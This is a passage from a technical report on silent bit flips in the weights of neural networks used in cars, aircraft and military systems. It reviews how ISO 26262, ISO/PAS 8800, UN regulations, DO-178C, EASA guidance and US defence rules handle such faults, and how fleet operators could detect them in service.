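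The 3/*n* rule also requires the injections to be random. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes training a program to choose each fault according to how much diagnostic coverage the previous ones gained relative to the resources they used. That could be a good way to find gaps in a safety mechanism, but the rule does not apply to faults chosen this way.

A budget for the weights also leaves out the memory that holds the images. Vasu and Guruvareddiar, who work at Intel, simulated bit flips in the memory of image and video encoders, which is outside the network. In three of about 1,300 simulations with still images, a classifier then gave the wrong answer, in one case labelling a cat as a tiger. In one video test, a detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false objects, was 0.959, where 1 would mean that its results fully matched those on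 the undamaged video. They call this a loss of about 5%, although it is closer to 4%.

A large memory can raise the single-point fault metric without making the car safer. Suppose the rest of the hardware has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 50 FIT is dangerous. Its metric is 95%, which fails ASIL D. Adding the memory that holds the weights raises the total to 19,600 FIT and the dangerous part to 55.8 FIT, so the metric becomes 99.7%, but the car still misses the hourly target by a wide margin. ISO 26262 allows a separate metric for transient faults, which avoids this distortion, so the assessor should ask for it.

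### What the rest of ISO 26262 adds

A low hourly failure rate is not enough to satisfy the standard. At ASIL C and D, engineers must also justify single-point faults with evidence of dedicated measures, such as extra design margin or burn-in tests (running new parts hot to expose weak ones). Those measures do little against neutrons, so a designer who leaves ECC off and relies on the 5.8 FIT figure would struggle to meet this requirement.

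Safety mechanisms must also act within the fault-tolerant time interval. Engineers must look for dependent failures, where one cause disables two supposedly independent parts. Two processors that load their weights from the same copy are a clear example, though an analyst who considers only shared power supplies and clocks could miss it. For higher ASILs, someone independent of the development team must review the work.

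ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at several stages, more strongly as the ASIL rises, and a manufacturer that leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify its alternative. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* describes extensive fault injection as a requirement of the standard, and states that covering every possible fault on a complex automotive chip is prohibitively expensive. Fault injection tests mainly show that safety mechanisms respond correctly. For example, a tester could flip a bit in a protected word and check that ECC repairs it, without running the neural network.

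Chip makers and carmakers often share responsibility for the numbers. A chip maker usually analyses its product before knowing which car it will go into, and records its assumptions about use. It can supply flip rates and ECC coverage, but it cannot know what share of flips will harm a network that a carmaker has yet to train. The carmaker must measure that share and repeat the measurement when the network changes. In the example, that share accounts for the entire difference between 18,600 FIT and 5.8 FIT, so an assessor should find out who measured it and on which version of the model.

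### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

A camera network can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk even when every transistor works and every weight is correct. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Simkin (2021) summarises the standard's subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or inadequate system performance. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these weaknesses, improve the design, and test until the remaining risk is acceptable.

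A flipped weight is a hardware fault, so it belongs under ISO 26262. But on the road it can look exactly like a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers, and the evidence gathered under both standards can miss its effects. Suppose a healthy network misses one in 1,000 pedestrians at dusk, and the developers have shown under ISO 21448 that the rest of the system can cope with this. A corrupted weight then raises the miss rate to one in 100. The ISO 21448 evidence no longer holds, because it describes the healthy network. The fault-injection team may have classed the same flip as safe because its simulated drives took place at noon. Both teams can have done their work correctly without anyone examining the corrupted network at dusk.

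### ISO/PAS 8800: AI in road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, comes closest to addressing silent hardware failures in AI systems. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements", and gives the trained model as an example of an AI element. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, and already lists this one for revision.

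ISO/PAS 8800 covers hardware faults only briefly. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets out many of its mandatory requirements. Under one of these, developers must fulfil the older standard, ISO 26262, to argue that the risk from random hardware faults is reasonable. The metrics in ISO 26262, however, do not distinguish a neural network's weights from any other data in memory.

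**Fault models.** A clause in the chapter on basic concepts covers "error concepts, fault models and causal models", including classes of root cause and a way of grading errors by their effect on safety. ISO describes the causal model as a way to understand functional insufficiencies, and the document's safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies". An annex compares ISO 26262 with what machine learning needs. In the August 2024 draft, that comparison had separate headings for Part 4 of ISO 26262, on whole systems, and Part 6, on software, but not for Part 5, which contains the hardware metrics.

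**Architecture.** Developers must define measures that reduce the risk from errors in AI components and argue that those measures work. They must also identify differences between the computer used to develop the network and the one in the vehicle, and evaluate how those differences could affect safety. An assessor can use this second requirement to raise differences that clearly bear on the weights, such as testing on a server with ECC when the car's computer has none, or changing from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers.

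**Testing.** Developers must test AI components both alone and as part of the integrated system, and every component test needs pass/fail criteria. The tests must also provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. None of the testing requirements that Hawkins lists mentions changing the parameters, but they refer to the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, including "error guessing", where testers use their experience to decide what might go wrong. Testers who know about bit flips could use this method to justify injecting them, but a tester unaware of bit flips would still conform without doing so.

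Hawkins gives a worked example of a network that recognises stop signs, in which the requirements cover changes in the scene but not corrupted weights. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when one is within 80 metres. Hawkins turns this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the network must maintain in rain, fog, glare and varying light, and when the sign is partly hidden or damaged. One test adds increasing haze to the pictures until the score drops below 0.90. Hawkins states at the outset that the example assumes random hardware failures have been addressed elsewhere.

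A corrupted copy of this network could pass the same test. If a flipped weight lowered its score from 0.92 to 0.91, it would still meet the requirement. As the earlier Faster R-CNN results showed, a detector can miss many more objects with little change in its average precision.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods by integrity level, according to the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. ISO 26262 recommends more demanding tests for ASIL D than for ASIL A, but under ISO/PAS 8800 the developer and the assessor have to decide how much testing is enough. ISO states that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so the document concentrates on how to build a safety argument for a particular project.

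### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. ISO describes one annex as applying ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. A developer who follows that annex will probably also use ISO 26262 for hardware faults.

UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without a human driver or supervisor, is organised around the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, common mistakes, and points on which a developer may deviate only with a stated reason. It sets no failure rate of its own, so an assessor can reject a case that omits corrupted parameters even if the hardware meets 10 FIT. A developer can also propose weak evidence, and the result then depends on whether the assessor knows enough to challenge it.

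### A chip maker's claimed evidence

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* is an example of the evidence a supplier publishes. Everything in this paragraph is the company's own claim. NVIDIA describes Halos, a safety programme announced in March 2025 that covers its automotive chips, software and design principles. Halos includes a laboratory that inspects partners' software and systems on NVIDIA's driving platform. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the laboratory for standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and several UN regulations, among them Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. NVIDIA also describes an architecture with diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software.

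Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory is competent to inspect against those standards. It does not measure how often bits flip in a chip or how a flip affects a particular network. The laboratory also belongs to the company whose platform it inspects, so an assessor should ask how the laboratory keeps its judgements independent.

In the same report, NVIDIA promotes end-to-end driving, in which one large model turns sensor data directly into a path for the vehicle. This leaves fewer intermediate results to cross-check, and one corrupted weight could affect everything from detection to steering. Redundancy then has to come from a second system with its own parameters. An assessor can ask to see that second system and what happens when a tester corrupts the first.

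### Approval rules in October 2026

Many countries belong to a 1958 agreement under which one country's authority examines and approves a vehicle type before sale, and the others accept that approval. The United States, Canada and China are outside it and take part in a parallel 1998 agreement, whose technical regulations each country has to turn into its own law.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There were two votes on identical rules, one under each of two agreements (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties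 (at least 13) object within six months. That looks unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote, which was unanimous. Officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Position in early October 2026 | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period runs until the end of January 2027 | Automated driving systems, 1958 agreement |
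| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Approved in June 2026, awaiting national laws | Automated driving systems, 1998 agreement |
| UN Regulation 171 | In force since September 2024 | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with a consolidated text of March 2026 | Driving systems of fully automated vehicles |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 | Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving |
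| US federal safety standards | In force, with no approval before sale | All new vehicles |

None of these rules appears to require fault injection into a model's parameters. The new UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

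The regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) address failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* summarises guidance on how a system should perform in "nominal, critical, and failure situations". A June 2026 amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns the manufacturer's description of how the system responds to failures, for example through fallback operation, redundancy or the removal of automated functions. A car can respond only to a failure that something has detected, so a manufacturer could describe every fallback fully and honestly without mentioning a flipped bit in a model weight that raises no alarm. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the text, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

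UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, requires a test closer to fault injection. The approval authority must apply false output signals that imitate a fault in at least one unit and check how the system reacts. If the authority chose the camera computer and made it report an empty road, the test would show whether anything else in the car detected the error, but not which flipped weights could produce such an output, or how often.

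*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the EU. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver-assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible. This is the category closest to OpenPilot, the system in which most of the published fault-injection hazards occurred.

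GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when the person on standby fails to take over. The car should stop at the roadside if it can, or in its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. Like the emergency stops described earlier, this manoeuvre requires perception that does not depend on the failed network. China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

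In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve designs before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Federal standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no test of how well an automated system drives. A carmaker may follow ISO 26262 fully, partly or not at all, and the public may never see its safety analysis.

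That could change slowly. In its Federal Register *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked how the draft UN text might relate to future US action. It listed the draft's main requirements, including a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. According to the notice, each country that signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start work on incorporating some or all of the text. For a UN working group meeting in October 2026, NHTSA also submitted a list of possible chapters on automated driving, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The list has chapters on the safety case, verification and maintenance, but none specifically on hardware faults.

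### Cybersecurity and software updates

UN Regulations 155 and 156 cover the deliberate changes that the failure-rate budget leaves out. They apply in countries that have adopted them under the 1958 agreement.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, put protections in place and test them. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider, including falsification of the configuration parameters of key functions, such as braking data or the threshold for firing an airbag. The weights of a driving network fit that description, although the annex was written for much smaller sets of numbers. An assessor can ask who can write to the weights in storage and in memory, and whether the manufacturer has tried to change them. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to find out which weights would do the most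 damage if altered.

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect the authenticity and integrity of each software update, record which software is in which vehicle, and assess whether an update affects systems that an authority has approved. A signature check at installation meets much of this, but it doesn't protect the weights once they are in memory.

The duty to assess each update may be more useful to an assessor, because fault-injection results apply only to the version of the network tested. In the budget example, the hardware would still have 18,600 FIT after a network update, but the 5.8 FIT figure would be based on 9,604 injections into a network the car no longer uses. The assessor can ask whether the manufacturer repeated the injections.

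## What aviation and military assurance checks

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it enters service, and the manufacturer must show them that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Neutrons can cause bit flips and are hundreds of times more common at a jet's cruising height than on the ground, so aircraft designers must treat bit flips as a normal operating condition. Military programmes borrow much of the civil system and add their own rules for weapons and AI.

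### How civil aviation divides the work

Engineers have known since the early 1990s that neutrons flip bits in aircraft memory. Even so, designers had no formal guidance on single-event effects (what one particle does to a circuit) until recently, according to *Single event effect general risk to avionics* from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigators. The report says there were no specific certification requirements for them either. *Comparative Analysis of the Aeronautical Certification Process* describes the certification process for ionising radiation as fairly new and still under discussion.

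The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) memorandum *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018) gives manufacturers a method of analysis for showing that these effects are acceptable. It covers aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. EASA's safety bulletin *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) refers to the memorandum and to IEC 62396, the international standard on radiation in avionics.

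Several other documents affect what happens to a flipped weight. Europe publishes equivalents under other numbers, such as ED-12C for DO-178C.

| Document | Edition | Subject | Bearing on a flipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | December 2023 | Development of aircraft and systems | Sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function that uses the network |
| ARP4761A | December 2023 | Safety assessment | Adds up random failures and looks for shared causes |
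| DO-178C | December 2011 | Software | Requires proof that the stored parameter file is right |
| DO-254 | April 2000 | Electronic hardware | Aims to remove design mistakes, such as an ECC circuit that does not work |
| IEC 62396 | Several parts, including 2013 and 2016 | Atmospheric radiation | Helps engineers estimate flip rates and choose protections |

IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2016), the first part of IEC 62396, describes atmospheric radiation up to 60,000 feet (18.3 km) and how to design for it. The third part, IEC (2013), gives methods for whole systems, and the results of these methods become evidence for certification. EUROCAE's *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2018), a joint report with the American standards body SAE, covers how to use such an analysis in a safety assessment.

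### What the failure limits allow

Engineers classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a hazardous one below 10⁻⁷ and a major one below 10⁻⁵. The classification also sets the development assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones. A higher level requires more evidence that the developers have found their own mistakes.

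The network in the fleet example has 200 megabits of weights in on-chip memory. At 12,000 metres, it would have about one flip every two hours without ECC. If ECC removes all but one error in 1,000, the rate falls to one every 2,000 hours. Dividing each limit by the flip rate gives the largest share of flips that can be allowed to cause the failure.

| Failure | DAL | Limit per flight hour | Without ECC | With ECC |
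|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500,000 |

Without ECC, even one critical bit among the network's 200 million would exceed the catastrophic limit. With ECC, the limit for a major failure is easy to meet. By the 3/*n* rule, 150 fault injections with no harmful result would support it, provided that they reproduce the multi-bit errors that get past ECC. As with the cars, each limit would have to cover faults in other hardware as well as in the weights, and beam data would have to replace the second-hand flip rate.

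These limits apply to random hardware failures. EASA explains in its Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) that aviation safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and do not calculate a failure rate for software. Developers control software errors through the quality of their work. A flipped weight involves both hardware and software, because the memory chip fails at random but the effect depends on the trained model. As with chip makers and carmakers, the engineer who knows how often weights flip may not be able to measure the effect.

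### Weights as parameter data

DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a set of data that changes how software behaves without changing its executable code. Manufacturers use this category for configuration tables, among other things, and a file of model weights appears to fit the definition. The developer must show that the file has the required structure and correct values, and must control its versions.

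An engineer can check a configuration table against the system's requirements, for example by looking up the highest speed at which the flaps may extend, but nobody can check a neural network weight this way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits how far developers can trace them to requirements. In practice, a "correct" weight can only mean one that matches the file the developer trained and tested. A hash can confirm the match when the computer loads the file, but DO-178C does not specifically require the computer to repeat the check during flight.

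DO-178C calls for tests on the target computer to reveal wrong software responses to hardware failures. If the requirements state what the software must do when ECC reports an uncorrectable error, testers can trigger that error and check the response. They have no equivalent test for a silent bit flip unless there is a requirement to detect it.

Code coverage, another of its measures, is not useful for neural networks. Developers of critical software record how much of the code their tests have run, because code that hasn't been run may hide a mistake. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Such coverage therefore provides no evidence about what would happen if a weight changed.

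DO-254 helps most when the manufacturer designs its own chip and can examine the ECC and comparison circuits. A manufacturer that uses a commercial accelerator rarely has the design data, so it has to rely on the supplier's documents and its own tests.

### The unfinished standard for machine learning

SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026.

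The August 2025 draft covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C. It leaves out information security, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. The slides cover hardware briefly. Sensors, graphics processors and memory devices "are treated as random hardware", while a deployed model counts as software and is either correct or incorrect. This division leaves the rate of bit flips to the existing hardware analysis, which may include the memory chip's failure rate without measuring how a flip affects the network.

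Like ISO/PAS 8800, the draft pays more attention to moving a model onto its target hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the developer must ensure that the model keeps its trained performance when mapped onto the actual system. Engineers can check this only after integrating the software with the chip. Such a test would reveal a bad conversion to 8-bit integers, for example. It might also reveal a defective chip, but only in the unit tested, and it would not show how the network behaves if a bit flips later.

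According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model. The FAA wants measurements of six characteristics, including precision, expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Fault injection similarly measures how the output changes when the weights change. It is not on the FAA's list, but an applicant could offer it as an extension of the sensitivity evidence.

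The same paper describes an early approval route that needed no new standard. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a DAL D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The evidence covered the network's design, training data and test results. A bit flip that caused a wrong recommendation would matter little, so the case provides no precedent for a network that steers.

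### EASA's AI rules

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal.

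The technical detail is in EASA's concept papers, which are guidance and not law. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comment, and says it adds coverage of reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. The details below come from Issue 02 and may change when Issue 03 is final.

Issue 02 initially rules out AI components that contain DAL A or B items. It also prevents developers from assigning a lower level to an item within such a component. For models that qualify, applicants measure performance and use it to estimate the probability of each failure mode, first for the trained model and again for the version that runs on the aircraft. The estimates must be conservative, with margins for how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data.

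These measurements describe a healthy model. The applicant next works out how later software changes the failure probabilities, and EASA notes that this software usually improves them. Corrupted weights can make this calculation wrong. Suppose that a landing camera's network misses the runway in one frame in 1,000, and the software loses track of the runway only after five misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 1 in 10¹⁵. Now suppose that on one flight in 100,000, a corrupted weight makes the network miss the runway in every frame. The average miss rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.101%, but the software loses track of the runway on one flight in 100,000.

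A healthy network's misses are not fully independent either, because consecutive frames look alike. But the comparison shows how a fault that barely changes the measured accuracy can account for most of the risk. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. An assessor can ask for the same evidence about errors across frames when a safety case relies on combining them.

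Under EASA's guidance, a manufacturer that moves an approved model to a new computer has to meet all 11 implementation objectives again, but can generally keep its training evidence. Any fault-injection results should count as implementation evidence and be produced again, because the number format, memory and ECC may all have changed.

EASA's security guidance describes three attacks in detail: altering the inputs, tampering with data to change the model's behaviour, and querying the model repeatedly to learn about it. Flipping bits in stored weights is not among them. Applicants still have to identify specific threats that AI introduces, so an assessor can reasonably ask about bit flips.

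### US defence rules in programme order

EASA's rules do not cover military aircraft, and the AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use. US weapons programmes follow a different set of documents, starting with those on hazard analysis. The table also includes British and NATO documents.

| Document and edition | Hardware faults | Performance of the model | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
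| MIL-STD-882E (May 2012, amended September 2023) | Hazard analysis includes hardware causes | No accuracy requirement | An analyst may list a flipped weight as a cause |
| MIL-HDBK-516C (December 2014) | Criteria for the integrity and redundancy of flight computers | Relevant only if flight safety depends on it | A programme may add its own criterion |
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Malfunctions count as a cause of failure | The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions | It must be robust enough to minimise unintended engagements |
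| DoDM 5000.101 (December 2024) | Faults that happen to occur in tests | Performance of the whole system on realistic missions | No specific link |
| UK JSP 936, Part 1 (November 2024) | Mostly left to existing safety rules | Testing throughout the system's life | The safety case can join them |
| NATO's AI principles (2021) | No numerical limit | Tests of safety and robustness within a defined use | No specific link |
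| NATO STANAG 4671 | Limits that depend on severity, for large fixed-wing drones | No rule specific to trained models | Possible through the safety assessment |

None of these documents appears to require a programme to inject faults into a model's parameters. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) began a broad rewrite of its acquisition policies in November 2025, so an assessor should check for later editions before using any of its documents in a contract.

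Under **MIL-STD-882E**, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. Unless a programme sets its own scale, the lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists is less than one in a million over the life of the item, so the equivalent hourly limit depends on how long the item operates. For a drone with a life of 20,000 flight hours, the limit is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which is 20 times stricter than the civil limit for a catastrophic failure. For a missile that flies once for ten minutes, it is 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A programme may proceed with a higher risk if a sufficiently senior official accepts it.

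The standard treats software differently on the grounds that the failure probability of a software function is very hard to determine. Engineers combine the severity of the hazard with the software's degree of control to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. If a mistake could kill somebody and nothing can intervene in time, the index is 1, and the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. If the software only provides information for an operator's decision, the index for the same severity is 3, and analysis of the design and code is not compulsory.

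Silent corruption weakens the case for the lower rating, because an operator who relies on the network's output is unlikely to notice an object missing from it. An analyst could also meet the requirement to analyse code by examining every line of the program without considering the weights.

**MIL-HDBK-516C** lists criteria from which each programme builds its own basis for airworthiness certification, including criteria for the computer systems that flight depends on. Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft can fly safely, so it may not cover a network that identifies targets, even if that network runs on a chip that also helps steer the aircraft. In that case, the assessor should check that a fault in the targeting network cannot disturb the flight software.

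**Directive 3000.09** covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review some of these before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's definition of failure includes malfunctions, software errors, cyber attacks and jamming, which is broad enough to include a corrupted model weight, whatever the cause. The directive also requires new verification and testing when a weapon changes after its operational tests. A new set of model weights triggers this requirement, but an undetected bit flip in service does not, because nobody knows the weapon has changed.

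**DoDM 5000.101** covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which examine whether military users can carry out their missions with the system. A realistic mission may reveal weaknesses that a laboratory test would miss, but a few dozen missions are unlikely to include a harmful bit flip. If one did occur, testers could easily record it as an ordinary model error unless they checked the weights afterwards.

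### British and NATO requirements

JSP 936 sets out how the UK Ministry of Defence should make AI dependable, and makes named people responsible for doing so. One of the ministry's AI principles is that systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The engineering detail comes from Defence Standard 00-056, which requires a safety case, and Defence Standard 00-055, which covers software and programmable hardware. An assessor could use the two standards together to demand fault-injection results, because a safety case has to address credible causes of harm. As with UL 4600 for road vehicles, much depends on whether the assessor knows enough to ask for those results.

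NATO has no single equivalent. Its 2021 principles call for testing and assurance across a system's life, and its revised AI strategy of July 2024 aims for a shared approach to testing among the allies. STANAG 4671 is more concrete, but it covers the airworthiness of large drones, not the accuracy of their networks, so a drone could meet it even if nobody has tested its targeting network with a corrupted weight.

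### Fewer testers and faster approval

In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office oversees tests that the armed services carry out, so the cut reduced the number of independent specialists who can question a test plan but did not directly remove the services' own testers. The law still requires operational testing of major systems before full production.

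The department's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 aimed to speed up approval. It set a target of deploying the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, named testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and provided for a board that could waive requirements not set by law.

The 30-day target concerns general-purpose models, and applying it to a drone's vision network would be an inference. But a similar pace there would conflict with the sample sizes calculated earlier. At one minute per simulation, one machine would need 39 days to run the 55,800 harmless injections required for a 1 FIT budget. More machines would shorten this, so a programme that wants fast updates has to pay for enough test capacity in advance.

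### What is different about military use

The civil calculation gives risk per flight hour, which works well when the computer reloads its weights before each flight. A surveillance drone may stay airborne for 30 hours. At 6,000 metres and without ECC, the example network would have about two flips in that time, and each wrong weight would stay in use for 15 hours on average. The safety case should state when the drone reloads or checks its weights in flight, and which functions it can do without during that time.

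An electromagnetic attack may disturb both channels of a duplicated computer, because a strong microwave pulse can induce voltages in several circuits at once. Military programmes already expose equipment and whole platforms to strong fields under MIL-STD-461 and MIL-STD-464, but testers could miss a changed weight if they only check that the computer keeps running. Hashing the weights and running the network on the same stored images before and after each exposure would reveal lasting corruption with little extra work. Public evidence is lacking on whether such attacks silently corrupt neural networks, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

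A missile may spend ten years in storage and then have to work at once. Its main memory loses its contents when the power is off, so the model's weights are kept in flash memory, which slowly loses charge. Missiles from one batch use the same type of memory and have similar storage histories, so several may develop errors at about the same time. A hash check at launch would be quick, but the designer has to decide what happens if the check fails. A second copy in a separate memory chip would help, provided somebody tests both copies during storage.

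At the data-centre defect rates given earlier, 1,000 drones built with commercial chips would include between 0.4 and 1 that can silently compute wrong results. A buyer placing a small military order has little power to demand beam data or advance notice when the supplier changes the chip. After such a change, the buyer's earlier measurements may no longer apply, even though the part has the same name.

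A missile programme accumulates service experience slowly. Sixty test flights of ten minutes each provide ten operating hours. If nothing goes wrong, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 failures per hour, or 5% per flight. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 300,000 hours without a failure. The 100,000 cars in the fleet example accumulate that many hours in three days, but a missile programme never will, so its safety case has to rely almost entirely on component tests, fault injection and analysis.

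Secrecy makes test evidence harder to check. A list of a network's most critical weights would help an attacker, so a programme has good reason to classify it. But if the programme also classifies the chip's bit-flip rate, another team using the same chip may repeat the test or assume a lower one. Outside researchers cannot verify the result, and an allied government that buys the weapon may receive only a statement that the weapon passed. A buyer can at least ask to choose some of the injected faults and watch the runs at the supplier's site, leaving the data there.

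## Finding silent failures in service and after an accident

Tests before approval cannot show which vehicles will end up with an incorrect model weight years later. Operators have to detect these errors using data from vehicles in service, and accident investigators have to rely on whatever data the vehicle recorded.

### Noticing a corrupted model in use

The run-time checks described earlier protect one vehicle within a fraction of a second. An operator with records from many trips can also use slower methods.

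| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the errors ECC corrects | Failing memory cells, radiation, some attacks | Anything ECC does not detect | Replacing a healthy computer |
| Hashing the weights at the start and end of a trip | Any lasting change in the copy it reads | Faulty arithmetic, and weights reloaded before the trip ends | A car off the road because someone compared it with the wrong software version |
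| Recording disagreement between channels | A fault in one channel | The same wrong weight in both | Needless braking if the car reacts, or wasted storage if it only records |
| Replaying recorded inputs on a clean computer | Any fault that changed the recorded outputs | Faults that affect only other inputs, and errors in the released model | An engineer's time |
| Comparing cars across the fleet | A car that performs worse than the rest | Errors that every car shares | An inspection, often for a dirty lens |

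A log of corrected errors is much more useful if it records the address of each error as well as the count. With ECC on, a car in the fleet example would correct about 0.35 flips a year at the higher rate. If the operator called in every car with two corrections in a month, it would call in about 500 healthy cars a year out of 100,000 because of random flips. Waiting for three corrections would cut that to about five. But two corrections at the same address nearly always mean a failing cell, since separate neutrons almost never hit the same word.

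Someone also has to collect the counts. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes software for the Airbus A380's landing gear that kept three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted. It repaired a damaged copy from the others and recorded the number of corruptions in permanent memory. Daniels, who helped write the software, suspects that bit flips are common at cruising altitude but gives no figures from the aircraft.

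Hash comparisons have a precedent in aviation. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the report on Qantas Flight 72, describes a navigation unit that compared the software in its working memory with the permanent copy. The manufacturer had records of about 100 mismatches since 2000. Without ECC, the fleet of cars would have 96 mismatches a day, nearly all of them real but harmless changes. Calling in every car with a mismatch would be wasteful, so the computer can save the address and both values, then reload the weights. An engineer can later test the same flip on a copy of the network.

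The operator should record every disagreement between two identical channels. Channels that run different models often disagree even when both are working correctly, so for these the operator should look for a car whose rate of disagreement has risen above its own past level.

Replay needs the network's exact input, which takes a lot of storage. Eight cameras with 1.2 million pixels each, at 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, produce 432 MB a second. Saving one set of pictures a minute, with the network's raw outputs, takes less than 1 GB an hour. Ordinary video compression would spoil the comparison because it alters the pixels. If the network combines several frames, the car must also save the data the network carried over from earlier frames.

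Because real faults are rare, many of the cars flagged by a fleet comparison will be healthy. Suppose that 100 cars in 100,000 have a lasting fault, and a monthly comparison flags 80% of them along with 0.1% of the healthy cars. That makes 80 faulty cars and about 100 healthy ones. If only ten cars were faulty, the comparison would flag eight of them and still about 100 healthy ones. Replaying saved frames from each flagged car on a fault-free computer would clear most of the healthy cars without a workshop visit.

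Solar storms offer a natural experiment for testing whether radiation causes memory errors in aircraft. ATSB considers it most useful to compare the rate of events with the predicted neutron flux when judging whether radiation caused them. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, quotes an estimate that errors in aircraft memory could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte during a storm on 11 November 2025. At that rate, 25 MB of weights would have about 1.5 bit flips an hour. An airline that logged corrected errors on hundreds of aircraft could check whether its counts rose that day.

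### Why the evidence disappears

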